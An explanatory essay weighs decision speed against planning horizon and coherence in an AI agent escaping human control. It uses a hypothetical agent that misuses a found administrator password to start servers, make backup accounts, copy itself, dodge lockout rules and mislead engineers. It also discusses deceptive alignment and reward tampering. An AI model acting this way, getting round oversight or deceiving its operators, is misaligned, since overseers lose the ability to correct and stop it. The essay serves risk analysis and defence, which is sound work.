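# Speed or planning horizon: which matters more when an AI agent faces human opponents who adapt

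## What speed, planning horizon and adaptation mean in this dispute

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, and sees the result before choosing the next. Companies let agents work for hours on their software and networks, and sometimes an agent does something that nobody authorised. Writers on AI safety disagree about what would let such an agent defeat the people trying to stop it. Some think an agent could win without planning far ahead if it acted and revised its plans much faster than people can. Others think that escaping human control takes a long time, so an agent that cannot pursue a goal for weeks or months will fail however fast it is. "Speed" and "horizon" each refer to several quantities, and the two positions are hard to compare unless these are distinguished.

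Suppose a software company leaves an agent running overnight to repair a program that will not build. The agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and, without being asked, uses it to start servers on the company's cloud account. At some point an alert reaches the engineer on call. While the agent carries on, she has to work out what is happening, wake a colleague who can revoke the password, and check that nothing is still running.

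Each side repeats a *decision cycle* of observing, deciding and acting, and "speed" refers to the length of that cycle. The *speed ratio* is the length of the human cycle divided by the length of the agent's. Suppose the agent's cycle takes 30 seconds and the engineers' takes 20 minutes. The speed ratio is then 40, so the agent gets 40 moves for each of theirs. *Response latency* is only the time between an agent's observation and its answer. A faster model does not always make the agent faster, because an agent that answers in two seconds still has a decision cycle of over ten minutes if it must wait ten minutes for a server to start.

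*Response delay* is the time people take to effectively stop an agent after noticing one of its actions, usually several of their cycles. If the engineers need nine cycles, that is three hours, during which the agent gets 360 rounds. This doesn't include whatever the agent did before anyone noticed. The delay ends only when the response works, so revoking the password after 20 minutes doesn't end it if the agent made itself a second account after five.

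*Replanning* means dropping or revising the current plan when new observations arrive. Once the password stops working, an agent that replans looks for another way in instead of continuing to submit it. Replanning requires new observations, which many agents don't receive while they are thinking. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes synchronous environments, which stay paused until the agent acts, from real-time ones, which change at a fixed interval whether or not the agent has finished. If the agent has not finished, the environment records an empty action and continues, so the agent may end up responding to a situation that no longer exists. The paper's remedy is to feed each new observation into the agent's reasoning as it appears, instead of only after the agent acts.

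They also point out that a real-time environment with a long enough update interval becomes synchronous again. Similarly, in the contest at the software company, an agent that thinks for a minute is slow against an automatic defence that acts in milliseconds, but little changes while it thinks when its opponents are engineers who change something every 20 minutes.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

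The *planning horizon* is how far into the future an agent weighs the consequences of its present action. It is separate from speed, and Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built test games that vary the two independently. In one game, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic. Lengthening the shortest route across requires more look-ahead, while cutting the reasoning the agent can do before the cars move again increases the time pressure. An agent can also plan far ahead and still replan often, just as a chess player can look ten moves ahead and think afresh after every reply.

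*Coherence* is keeping to one objective over many steps, through setbacks, without losing track of it or undoing earlier work. It need not involve much foresight. A person can finish a thousand-piece jigsaw by thinking only about the next piece, as long as they do not wander off or break up the finished parts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted failed runs by cause in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and two of their categories look like lapses of coherence: abandoning the task early and repeating actions that had already failed. Together these account for 20 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 18 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Poor planning or choice of tools accounts for four of the GPT-4 failures and six of the o1 failures. Both models are old, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the counts are no guide to present agents. They do suggest that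 an agent can lose track of its objective without having planned badly.

The *task horizon* comes from the same paper. Its authors wrote it at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed professionals on most of them. For a task's length they took the geometric mean of the successful human attempts. They then ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve:

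$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each agent, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% task horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five gives a $\beta$ of about 0.86, which means an agent still completes roughly 23% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon.

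A task horizon is therefore a poor guide to what an agent cannot do, particularly if the agent can try more than once. Retrying doesn't always help, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third, so a second attempt might change the result only on the rest.

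The fourth meaning is how far into the future the agent cares about outcomes. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give the case of a farmer who eats all his stored grain during a famine and so cannot farm the next season. They treat it as a clash between short-term and long-term goals. The farmer may foresee the empty field but care less about next year than about today, in which case nothing is wrong with his planning horizon. The agent with the stolen password may care about nothing later than a working build by morning, and still plan several steps ahead and stick to the job all night.

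### Human hours and hours on the clock

The task horizon is the easiest of the four to misread, because METR states it in hours. METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long an AI can work independently. On the tasks they complete, agents are "typically several times faster than humans", according to METR, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. METR gives no exact times, since these vary greatly with the company serving the model and how the agent is set up.

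An agent that works five times as fast as a person, a number chosen only for illustration, would finish a 16-hour task (two full working days for a person) in 3 hours and 12 minutes. A month of work, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, would take it about 33 hours, or a day and a half running continuously. If the agent were only twice as fast, the same tasks would take 8 hours and three and a half days, but its task horizon would be the same, because the horizon doesn't directly measure speed.

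The claim that an escape takes weeks is therefore ambiguous. It could mean weeks of human labour, which an agent might finish in a weekend, or calendar weeks spent waiting for things the agent cannot hurry, such as a person's reply or a payment that has to clear.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real repair jobs from their own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR bases its task lengths on people who, like a new hire, have little prior knowledge of the job. Engineers defending a network they built are closer to the maintainers. A handful of repairs cannot establish that the same ratio holds for these engineers, but if it did, a 16-hour task would take them about one to three hours.

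METR's task horizon partly measures coherence. A typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time. A longer task horizon is therefore some evidence of better coherence, though it also reflects reasoning, knowledge and skill with tools.

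### Opponents who adapt

An *adaptive opponent* is a person or group that changes its behaviour in response to what the agent does. The engineers are adaptive opponents because they revoke the password when they learn that the agent has it, and then watch that account more closely. Against people, a trick may stop working because the agent used it. A rule that locks an account after five wrong passwords is not adaptive. It reacts the same way every time, so an agent that has discovered the rule can stop at four.

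An environment can also change without containing an opponent who adapts. In the games that Wen and colleagues built, cars keep moving, apples appear and vanish, and in a cooking game the agent shares a kitchen with a scripted partner whose behaviour shifts over time. These changes can hurt a slow agent's performance, but none of them comes from an opponent trying to beat it.

METR's tasks are further still from a contest. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that none of them involves interacting with other autonomous agents, that very few punish a single mistake, and that the environments typically change only when the agent changes them. Five tasks require code that can withstand an adversary, but even there the agent has no live opponent responding to its moves. This design is practical because scores are comparable only if every model faces the same problem, and an opponent who had learned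 from one model would present the next with a different problem. METR runs an agent six times on each task, and nothing the agent does in the first run makes the second harder.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether this general sort of untidiness matters by scoring tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes by itself. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they had improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. That is fair evidence that the upward trend does not depend on tidy tasks. It is little evidence about the effect of opponents, because none of the tasks included one. Kwa and colleagues expect competition to make tasks harder, and note that a single blunder in chess can greatly reduce the chance of winning.

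### Control, and how a late response loses it

*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The episode with the password would meet this definition if the agent had set up copies or accounts that the engineers could not remove, but not if they had shut everything down by morning. Barrett and colleagues also note that some writers mean a quick, overt takeover and others a gradual build-up over years. The argument about speed and horizon mostly concerns the quick kind, in which identifiable people are trying to stop a particular system.

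Chin and colleagues define control more widely, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals are people's own, such as having food and shelter, so the definition covers much more than constraining an AI system. People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it, and they can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. The narrower definition better suits a contest between an agent and its operators, but the mechanisms Chin and colleagues describe apply to both.

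On this account, control requires a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do about it, and intervening. The idea has a long history in engineering and management, and one well-known version is the military theorist John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. A decision cycle is one turn of such a loop. The agent and the engineers each run a loop, and each side's interventions disturb the other's loop.

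The loop can break because one of its functions runs late. Chin and colleagues describe a political party that uses a months-old poll to decide where to campaign, although a scandal has since turned the voters against it. An engineer who reads last night's logs in the morning is also working from old information. Their examples of late intervention are a driver who knows he should brake but reacts a moment too late, and a doctor who prescribes the right antibiotics, which arrive only after the infection has spread. The doctor's case is closer to that of a company that can't revoke a password until a manager approves. A loop can also fail when it senses quickly but decides badly. Chin and colleagues cite the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or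 predict her path.

A loop that works as designed can still be too weak. Chin and colleagues use the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, which holds that a system needs enough capacity to counteract the disturbances its environment produces. Capacity includes reaction time. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heating. Capacity also depends on what people are willing to do. A company that could disconnect its whole network, but will not do so at three in the morning because of one alert, has less capacity than its equipment would allow. The number of disturbances matters too. A missile defence that can stop any single missile may fail against a thousand at once, and engineers who could undo any one of the agent's actions may be unable to undo forty per cycle.

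One of their examples is a security guard who sees an entry point only every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes unobserved each time. An intruder who can force the door in two minutes can finish in one gap and doesn't need to plan for later ones. One who needs ten minutes has to spread the work over at least four gaps, leave nothing in between that the guard would notice, and remember how far he had got. If the guard does find scratches on the lock, he may change how often he checks the door.

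## The case that an agent needs sustained coherence to escape control

People who think an AI agent needs sustained coherence expect an escape from human control to resemble the intruder's ten-minute job at the guarded door, only lasting weeks or months. They argue as follows:

1. Getting out of human control and staying out takes many steps, and most steps depend on earlier ones having worked.
2. People go on responding for days and months after they notice that something is wrong.
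3. An agent that loses track of its objective during that time will stall or give itself away, and people will find it and stop it.
4. An agent therefore can't cause a lasting loss of control unless it can stay coherent for weeks or months.

The number of steps an escape takes depends on the agent's goal. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman suggest in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that an AI that wants to take over the world might plan to set up many companies to raise money, win political campaigns in several countries and build laboratories in secret. The agent with the stolen password could attempt something much smaller, but it would still need a computer outside the company to run on, a way to pay for it, and somewhere else to go when the provider closes the account.

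Long chains of dependent steps are hard because errors compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ends the attempt. It will complete 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% reliability per step, it will complete 500 steps about 61% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do much better. The calculation fits best where a mistake alerts people, because the agent can't undo that.

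The claim about people's response concerns what happens after the first night. The engineers might revoke the password by morning, but the company would go through its logs, hire investigators and warn the cloud provider, which might search for similar accounts for months. The agent would be hiding from people who knew more about it each week. This assumes that they stay interested and can still act against it. If the agent gained so much on the first night that no later response could work, it would not need to stay coherent for months.

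An agent could lose coherence in mundane ways, such as forgetting to pay for a server or logging in through an account it had decided to abandon. It is less clear that a single agent has to stay coherent throughout. A company can follow a plan for years while its staff come and go, because they leave records and check each other's work. Relatedly, Barak and Edelman think that individual intelligence has not limited what humanity can achieve since language developed. A series of short-lived agents with good notes might likewise stay on course for longer than any one of them could.

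### How far ahead an agent must care

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from advanced AI, asks what must be true of an AI before it will deliberately go rogue, meaning that it seeks and keeps power in ways its makers did not intend. He focuses on AIs that want power as a means to some later end. Such an AI must be able to make plans and act on them, consider plans that involve going rogue, and prefer going rogue to its best alternative.

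Two further conditions concern time. *Adequate execution coherence* means that the AI's later behaviour carries out the plan it chose earlier, instead of abandoning or undermining it. *Adequate time horizon* means that the AI cares about consequences far enough ahead to include both gaining power and using it for whatever it wanted.

Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help in principle, but the agent might not have time. Similarly, if the agent with the stolen password cares only about having a working build by morning, controlling a cloud provider by Thursday would not help it. An agent that cared about the next decade but forgot its plan by Tuesday would have a long enough time horizon but too little coherence.

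Carlsmith writes that the necessary planning horizon depends on how fast the AI can gain and use power, and he gives no figure in weeks or months. A faster agent can therefore manage with less patience. A plan of 2,000 actions takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds each and about four weeks at 20 minutes each, provided the agent never has to wait. Carlsmith still expects many of the most worrying plans, those that aim at large amounts of resources and power, to need "a decent amount of patience". This is a judgement about what such plans would involve. Someone who expected an AI to gain power more quickly could agree with him about what the horizon depends on and still reject the conclusion that escape takes months.

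Carlsmith is more confident that AIs will meet the coherence condition than the time-horizon condition. Companies want agents that can complete a week-long coding project or run a business, and an agent that keeps abandoning its plans can do neither. He sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the unlimited future, and thinks many useful tasks are too short to make a large bid for power worthwhile. But some tasks, such as managing a retirement portfolio, run for years. An AI could also acquire a longer horizon by accident, for example if it learned to avoid harm and took this to include harm in the distant future.

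A long escape is also less tempting. Carlsmith compares the AI's choice with that of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad failure would be, and how content she is with her job. If the theft took five separate transfers, each with a 50% chance of discovery, she would succeed about 3% of the time. She might then decide against it even though she is no more honest than before. An agent that knows it tends to lose track of long tasks has a similar reason not to start, although one that overrates its abilities may try anyway.

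These conditions apply to deliberate bids for power. An agent could escape control without meeting them, perhaps by copying itself onto many servers to finish a software build due that night, and people might then have trouble removing the copies. Carlsmith also thinks AIs that care only about the short term could do a lot of useful work. If so, people would have capable AIs to help them against an agent that plans for the long term.

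### Long-term AI against people with short-term AI

In their essay, Barak and Edelman agree that an AI would need long-term goals to take control from humanity, but they doubt that it would have much of an advantage over people in pursuing them. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI that can carry out strategies over years.

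They say a system has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was pursuing that goal. They call a goal long-term if planning for it is comparable to planning to take over the world in timescale, complexity and the number of other agents involved. Winning a game of chess or choosing shares to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal, while maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term one.

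Short-term and long-term AI differ mainly in whether people can judge the work without waiting for its long-term results. Engineers can test a bridge's design before anyone builds it, even though the bridge must stand for decades. Nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has followed it. Short-term AI in this sense can act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares. A month of programming could also count as short-term if tests show whether the program works, so an agent might have a very long task horizon and still be a short-term AI.

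Barak and Edelman argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to hold. Hypothesis 1 is that there will be a powerful AI with long-term goals. Hypothesis 2 is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company that restricts itself to short-term AI will fall far behind. They include Hypothesis 2 because a hostile AI would have to defeat the people of its own time, who will have the help of powerful short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other staffed entirely by AI.

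AI assistants could also speed up the engineers at the software company. If the assistants cut the engineers' decision cycle from 20 minutes to two, nine cycles would take 18 minutes, and the agent would get 36 rounds instead of 360. But the assistants help only as far as the engineers let them act. A rule that a manager must approve each change could keep the cycle at 20 minutes.

Hypothesis 2 also seems stronger than an escape requires. An agent can get away from one company on one night if the people on call have poor tools or don't use the good ones, even if long-term AIs don't dominate whole domains. Barak and Edelman's case is better for world takeover, because the agent would eventually have to face the best-equipped defenders.

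### How much foresight is worth in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman doubt Hypothesis 2 mainly because they think superior reasoning helps less the further ahead one looks. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over short periods. At longer ranges, small uncertainties grow, forecasts drift towards the long-run average, and the sophisticated model loses its advantage. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. They think that beyond some horizon even the ablest forecaster can't beat a rule of thumb that takes only modest ability to follow. They also think small initial differences in these systems can lead to very different outcomes, though they don't claim that the systems meet every formal condition for chaos.

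Barak and Edelman apply this to two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People can understand that reason and measure the result. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy with no such explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of possible replies can justify. The company would have to trust the AI blindly until the strategy succeeded. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because unexpected events upset elaborate plans. They also doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

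Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is less convincing. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above average, but earned a third as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

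Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated the essay with both authors, replied that chief executives also rely on experience, that firms choose them imperfectly, and that people have several kinds of ability that are only partly correlated. Edelman conceded that this might be the weakest point in the essay. The research group AI Impacts adds that a trade-off between intelligence and other useful qualities, such as charisma, would also explain the Swedish scores, if it exists. Boards might then pass over the most intelligent candidates even though intelligence helps.

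AI Impacts also objects to the argument from chaos itself. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing how to use them is difficult, so intelligence still gives some advantage where exact prediction is impossible. The group accepts that each further increase in intelligence may bring less benefit, but notes that this doesn't show the benefit is close to zero. People are also bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and a more capable AI could do better at those.

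Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The loss of information they describe is typical of systems with a bounded range of states. In those systems, forecasts for a distant date settle into the same distribution whatever the starting point, so knowing today's conditions stops helping. Resources and technology have no such bound on any scale that matters here. Economic growth and technical progress have continued over long periods, so what someone gains now can still make a difference much later. Long-term planning might therefore start from these slow processes and work back to what to do today.

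Barak answered that such a process has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule describes best, and a chaotic part, which is only noise over the long run. He argued that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise, so the simple rule will be more accurate in the end. Kosoy remained doubtful unless Barak could make the claim more rigorous.

They could both be right. If "acquire more resources" is a good simple rule, people can follow it as well as an AI can, and better foresight adds little. A small advantage in carrying out the rule would still accumulate. If two sides start level and one grows by 12% a year while the other grows by 10%, the faster-growing side will have about 70% more after 30 years. This takes persistence but hardly any foresight. Chaos therefore reduces the benefit of a long planning horizon much more than the benefit of coherence, and coherence is what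 the argument about escape requires.

### Long-range aims from short-range training

Barak and Edelman also give reasons based on how developers train AI. If a system receives a reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions, and each action could lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the length of the sequence. The same is true of an agent's chance of escaping when a single mistake ends the attempt.

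AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, partly avoided this problem because the rules allow few moves at a time and the program can return to an earlier position to try something else, which an agent in the real world can't do. When the essay came out, this method of training by reward had succeeded mainly in games. Companies have since used it widely to train agents on software tasks. This fits the essay's view that AI learns best where people can check the result, but it makes the essay's general pessimism about the method look dated.

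Barak and Edelman therefore expect at least some powerful AIs to come from training on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. They expect these systems to get most of their abilities from training, though the systems may later work over long periods. They estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a year, and expect future AIs to train on a trillion or so. A worker would need about half a million years to take in that many, although they give the figure as five million.

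They argue that such training would reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal were connected with doing well on the short-term objective. Their example is an AI that writes programs and also writes the tests for its future programs. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score on the present task, and collect high scores on later ones. But if training rewards each task separately, it doesn't favour that sacrifice. They point out that GPT-3, an early language model, likewise doesn't fill its answers with one endlessly repeated word, even though the repetition would soon become very easy to predict.

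If an AI did have long-term goals, developers might be able to extract its useful parts without the goals. Christiano replied that nobody had shown convincingly how to do this, and Edelman agreed that it would probably be extremely hard. Barak and Edelman also doubt that an AI could escape such limits by endlessly rewriting its own code, because its performance may depend on how much data and computing power it has.

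Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions, but disagreed mainly about where long-term goals could come from. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software, and scores each program by how it performs in its first hour of use. The training will favour good programs, but also programs that hide faults or fake the measurements. When the company discovers some of this tampering weeks later, it trains the AI to avoid it. The AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would eventually discover. In the second case, the AI has come to care about the distant future, although the company only wanted help with short tasks.

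Christiano described another route, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. An AI that already had a long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training, because doing badly might cause training to change that goal. Many long-term goals would therefore produce the good performance that developers reward, while few short-term goals would. He put the chance that this becomes a serious problem at perhaps 25%, and the chance of significant trouble from tampering at 40%, which he called a wild guess.

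Neither route needs the AI to be good at long-term planning, and Christiano allowed that it might be no better at this than humans. This weakens Barak and Edelman's case, because Hypothesis 2 could be true even if they are right about chaos. The most effective AIs would then have long-term goals because of how companies trained them, whether or not long-term strategies were useful. In Carlsmith's terms, such an AI would have an adequate time horizon but might still lack the coherence to carry out a plan.

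Barak replied that companies would split the job among separate AIs that write, test and evaluate the code, each with its own objective. Managers would set targets that people can understand, such as making a website respond faster. He was also unsure that companies should keep training an AI on its results once it was in use. He expected an AI that worked independently for long periods to consist of parts that each made progress people could follow, as a self-driving car might cross the United States by driving from one point to the next.

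Christiano thought this division of labour was likely, but not obviously safe. He compared it to people who know nothing about software overseeing senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. If the AIs that help people also have long-term goals, they might join the agent they are supposed to stop, and people aided by AI would no longer be the strong opponents the essay describes.

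Edelman objected that tampering would hurt the company using the AI, much as a dishonest employee would, so companies would have good reason to deal with it. He also argued that deceptive alignment would have to occur almost every time for Hypothesis 2 to hold, because otherwise people could use the AIs that lacked hidden goals. Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if deceptive alignment occurred only sometimes, but warned that people might be unable to tell which AIs had hidden goals.

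### Why early agents may be especially bad at long plans

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn has questioned the assumption, often made in discussions of AI takeover, that planning takes an AI little effort. According to this argument, as another participant relayed it in a later discussion, language-model agents may be particularly weak at plans of medium length and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first agents capable of serious harm could then be worse at planning than at other tasks. Good plans would take them more effort, so they would make fewer of them.

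The agent at the software company might, for example, use a rare skill to break into a server in minutes, then keep trying a password that the engineers revoked an hour earlier. The older models that Kwa and colleagues tested sometimes failed this way even when nobody was trying to stop them. Opponents would probably make this weakness a bigger problem for the agent, because they cause more plans to fail.

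If 1a3orn is right, people may see clumsy escape attempts before competent ones and could learn from each failure what to fix. How long this period lasts depends on how quickly agents improve at long tasks compared with their other abilities. Companies have a strong incentive to close that gap, because an agent that can recover from setbacks during a week-long coding project is worth much more to them. An agent that is bad at long plans may also not need them, and some people think a series of short, simple plans would be enough for it to escape.

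## The case that fast replanning is enough

Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-term planning can also support the view that fast replanning is enough. If elaborate plans fail because the world is too hard to predict, a capable agent has no reason to make them. It can take a short, simple action in a technical field where it is better than people, such as hacking, then look at the result and choose again. A commenter on their essay made roughly this argument.

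For the agent with the stolen password, a short plan might be to start one server that the engineers don't know about. If they find it, the agent checks which accounts still work and makes another short plan. An agent that will look again in 30 seconds has little need to guess what the engineers will do tomorrow.

This is a good answer to the claim that an agent must out-plan people over years, but it doesn't show that a series of short plans would let the agent escape. For that, either one plan must put the agent beyond people's reach, which the commenter assumed would happen early on, or the agent must keep gaining more from each plan than the engineers take back. It might do so by grabbing whatever money, accounts and computers it can. That takes little foresight, but the agent would still have to remember which accounts it holds and which the engineers are watching.

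The engineers can make short plans too, and AI assistants could help them with the same technical work. Short plans therefore give the agent an advantage only if it makes them better or faster than the engineers do.

### Events that outrun people

In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart compare the problem to stopping a car. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers before the driver reacts. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react travels about 28 metres before braking, and better brakes don't shorten that distance.

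One argument is that AI may change technology and society very quickly, while people need time to make choices that are better than random. They have to notice a problem, understand it and compare the possible responses. If events move fast enough, people will have no meaningful part in them, and a future that people don't keep choosing is likely to be bad for them.

The engineers at the software company can stop the agent in seconds by revoking a password, but they spend most of their three hours finding out what to do. The agent doesn't need to be clever or hostile to exploit that delay. If a faulty instruction made it start a server in every round, it would have 360 of them before anyone stopped it.

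But the engineers permanently lose control only if the agent does something during the 360 rounds that they can't reverse, such as copying itself to computers that nobody can trace. Even irreversible harm isn't always a loss of control. If the agent deleted the company's only backups and the engineers then shut it down, they would have lost the data but not control of the agent.

AI Impacts describes several kinds of speed, but only one, AI systems acting faster than the people they replace, concerns the length of a decision cycle. The others are how quickly new AI systems arrive, how quickly AI produces other technologies such as weapons, and how quickly society changes as a result. These could weaken control even if every individual agent were slow. For example, a company might stop each misbehaving agent by morning and still find that its safety rules didn't suit the next model.

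The pace of development also affects how much people can learn from clumsy escape attempts. AI Impacts quotes Carlsmith's worry that researchers and governments will have little time to act on the first serious warnings if highly capable agents follow soon after.

Grace and her co-authors list several objections to their own argument. AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies do. Deliberate steering may have had little to do with civilisation's survival so far, in which case losing it would matter less. The destruction of humanity would be so extreme that predicting it requires strong evidence. The argument also seems to apply to many technologies, so it may not help identify the dangerous ones.

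These objections make extinction look less likely, but they wouldn't help the engineers that night. AI will also speed up detecting and responding to problems, which is another item on the list and would help them.

### How far AI help lets people keep up

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security publication, argues that AI tools can cut the time for observing and interpreting almost to zero, but as long as a person makes the decision, the decision cycle runs at "augmented human speed, but human speed nonetheless". An adversary who lets the machine decide doesn't have this limit.

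The piece cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. Some of the attackers are people using AI tools, so the trend shows how little time defenders have but doesn't show what an agent could do by itself. The author wants faster automatic decisions mainly in network defence, where mistakes usually do less harm than in a missile strike, and accepts that human reviewers still catch errors that AI misses.

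People can partly overcome this limit by deciding in advance how to respond. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a shop employee who sees someone stealing chewing gum. Companies are usually slower than the people in them, but the employee can go after the thief at once because the company decided long before what its staff should do. The software company could likewise decide in advance that any account that starts servers at night loses its access until morning. A false alarm would mean losing a night's work, but a hospital would need to think much harder about a rule that disconnected its network.

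An agent could get round the software company's rule by waiting until nine in the morning to start its servers, just as it could get round the limit on wrong passwords. The engineers would then need some of their slow cycles to think of a better rule. Their advantage is that they can study the last incident for as long as they like before the next one. The agent can learn from the incident only if the rule hasn't already shut it down.

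Hiring more engineers helps less than one might expect. The reading-group notes point out that a person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one of them would alone. A larger team could check 50 servers more quickly, but might take just as long to realise that they needed checking.

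### When the opponent's picture is out of date

Speed might make people's decisions worse as well as late. John Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of military briefings from 1987 published as a book in 2018, recommends moving at a faster tempo than the adversary, or getting inside his observe-orient-decide-act loop. The adversary then can't form an accurate picture of events, so he overreacts or underreacts and becomes confused. *Initial Thoughts On Boyd* (2019) adds that the errors compound, because each wrong action leaves him further behind. The standard objection is that Boyd didn't think the faster side simply wins. Chuck Spinney, one of his closest associates, writes in *Speed versus Quickness* (2015) that orientation, the step in which each side interprets what it observes, is by far the most important part of the loop.

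Spinney's example is the Normandy landings of 1944. German ground forces had faster decision cycles than the Allies in tactical fighting. But the Allies had spent months persuading the German command that the invasion would come at Calais, partly by inventing an army. They could check from decoded messages whether the Germans believed it. The Germans held back their tanks long enough for the Allies to secure the beaches.

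Engineers could use the same method against a faster agent. They might leave a fake administrator password in a file and watch what the agent does with it. An agent that replans every 30 seconds on false information will only make more mistakes per hour. The agent could also deceive the engineers, perhaps by reporting that an ordinary fault had caused the alert, and it wouldn't need to be fast if they believed the report and went back to bed.

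Boyd's effect is also weaker where people can act without an accurate picture. An engineer who cuts off all of the company's cloud access doesn't need to know which account the agent is using. This is expensive, and it comes too late if the agent already has a server elsewhere. But the engineers' confusion during the night may not last. If the agent couldn't alter the logs, the engineers have a fixed record to read the next day and can work out what happened at their own pace. The agent would have to keep surprising them to keep them confused.

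### Thinking faster as having more time

Bostrom uses the term *speed superintelligence* for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example is a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from his book in which he imagines such a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the mind could order a new one and read a couple of scientific papers before the cup hit the carpet.

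In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes using a similar picture to explain AI risk. He shows people a slow-motion film in which the human figures barely move, then asks them to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world think and act 10 million times faster than people. The AIs would experience 10 million years, and people would seem to them about as lively as plants. Critch began doing this because people who heard a single story of AI going wrong tended to think of a way to prevent that story and stop worrying. He had tried the general argument on around 30 people, half with the film. This suggests the picture helps people think about the subject, but it isn't evidence that AI will be that fast.

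The figure of 10 million compares the speed of electronic components with that of brain cells. One commenter reconstructed it by dividing a processor's billion cycles per second by the roughly one hundred times per second a neuron can fire. A language model needs a huge number of processor operations to produce a single word, so the ratio is a poor guide to how quickly an agent decides. Other commenters also found the figure implausible, but one thought the argument would mostly hold at a speed-up of 100.

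At that ratio, one side gets less than four days to think for every year the other gets. A commenter suggested imagining a war, or a rivalry between two firms, in which the side with less time could talk in a perfectly secure room. That secrecy would hardly make up for the lost time.

The chat models of 2025 had no such advantage in reaction time. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) puts the delay before a typical model's first word at about half a second, which allows one or two responses a second, while people in conversation manage five to ten exchanges. METR found that agents save time largely by taking fewer actions. Much of the speed ratio of 40 at the software company also comes from the time engineers take to wake and persuade each other. One engineer at a keyboard with permission to act alone could reduce the ratio considerably.

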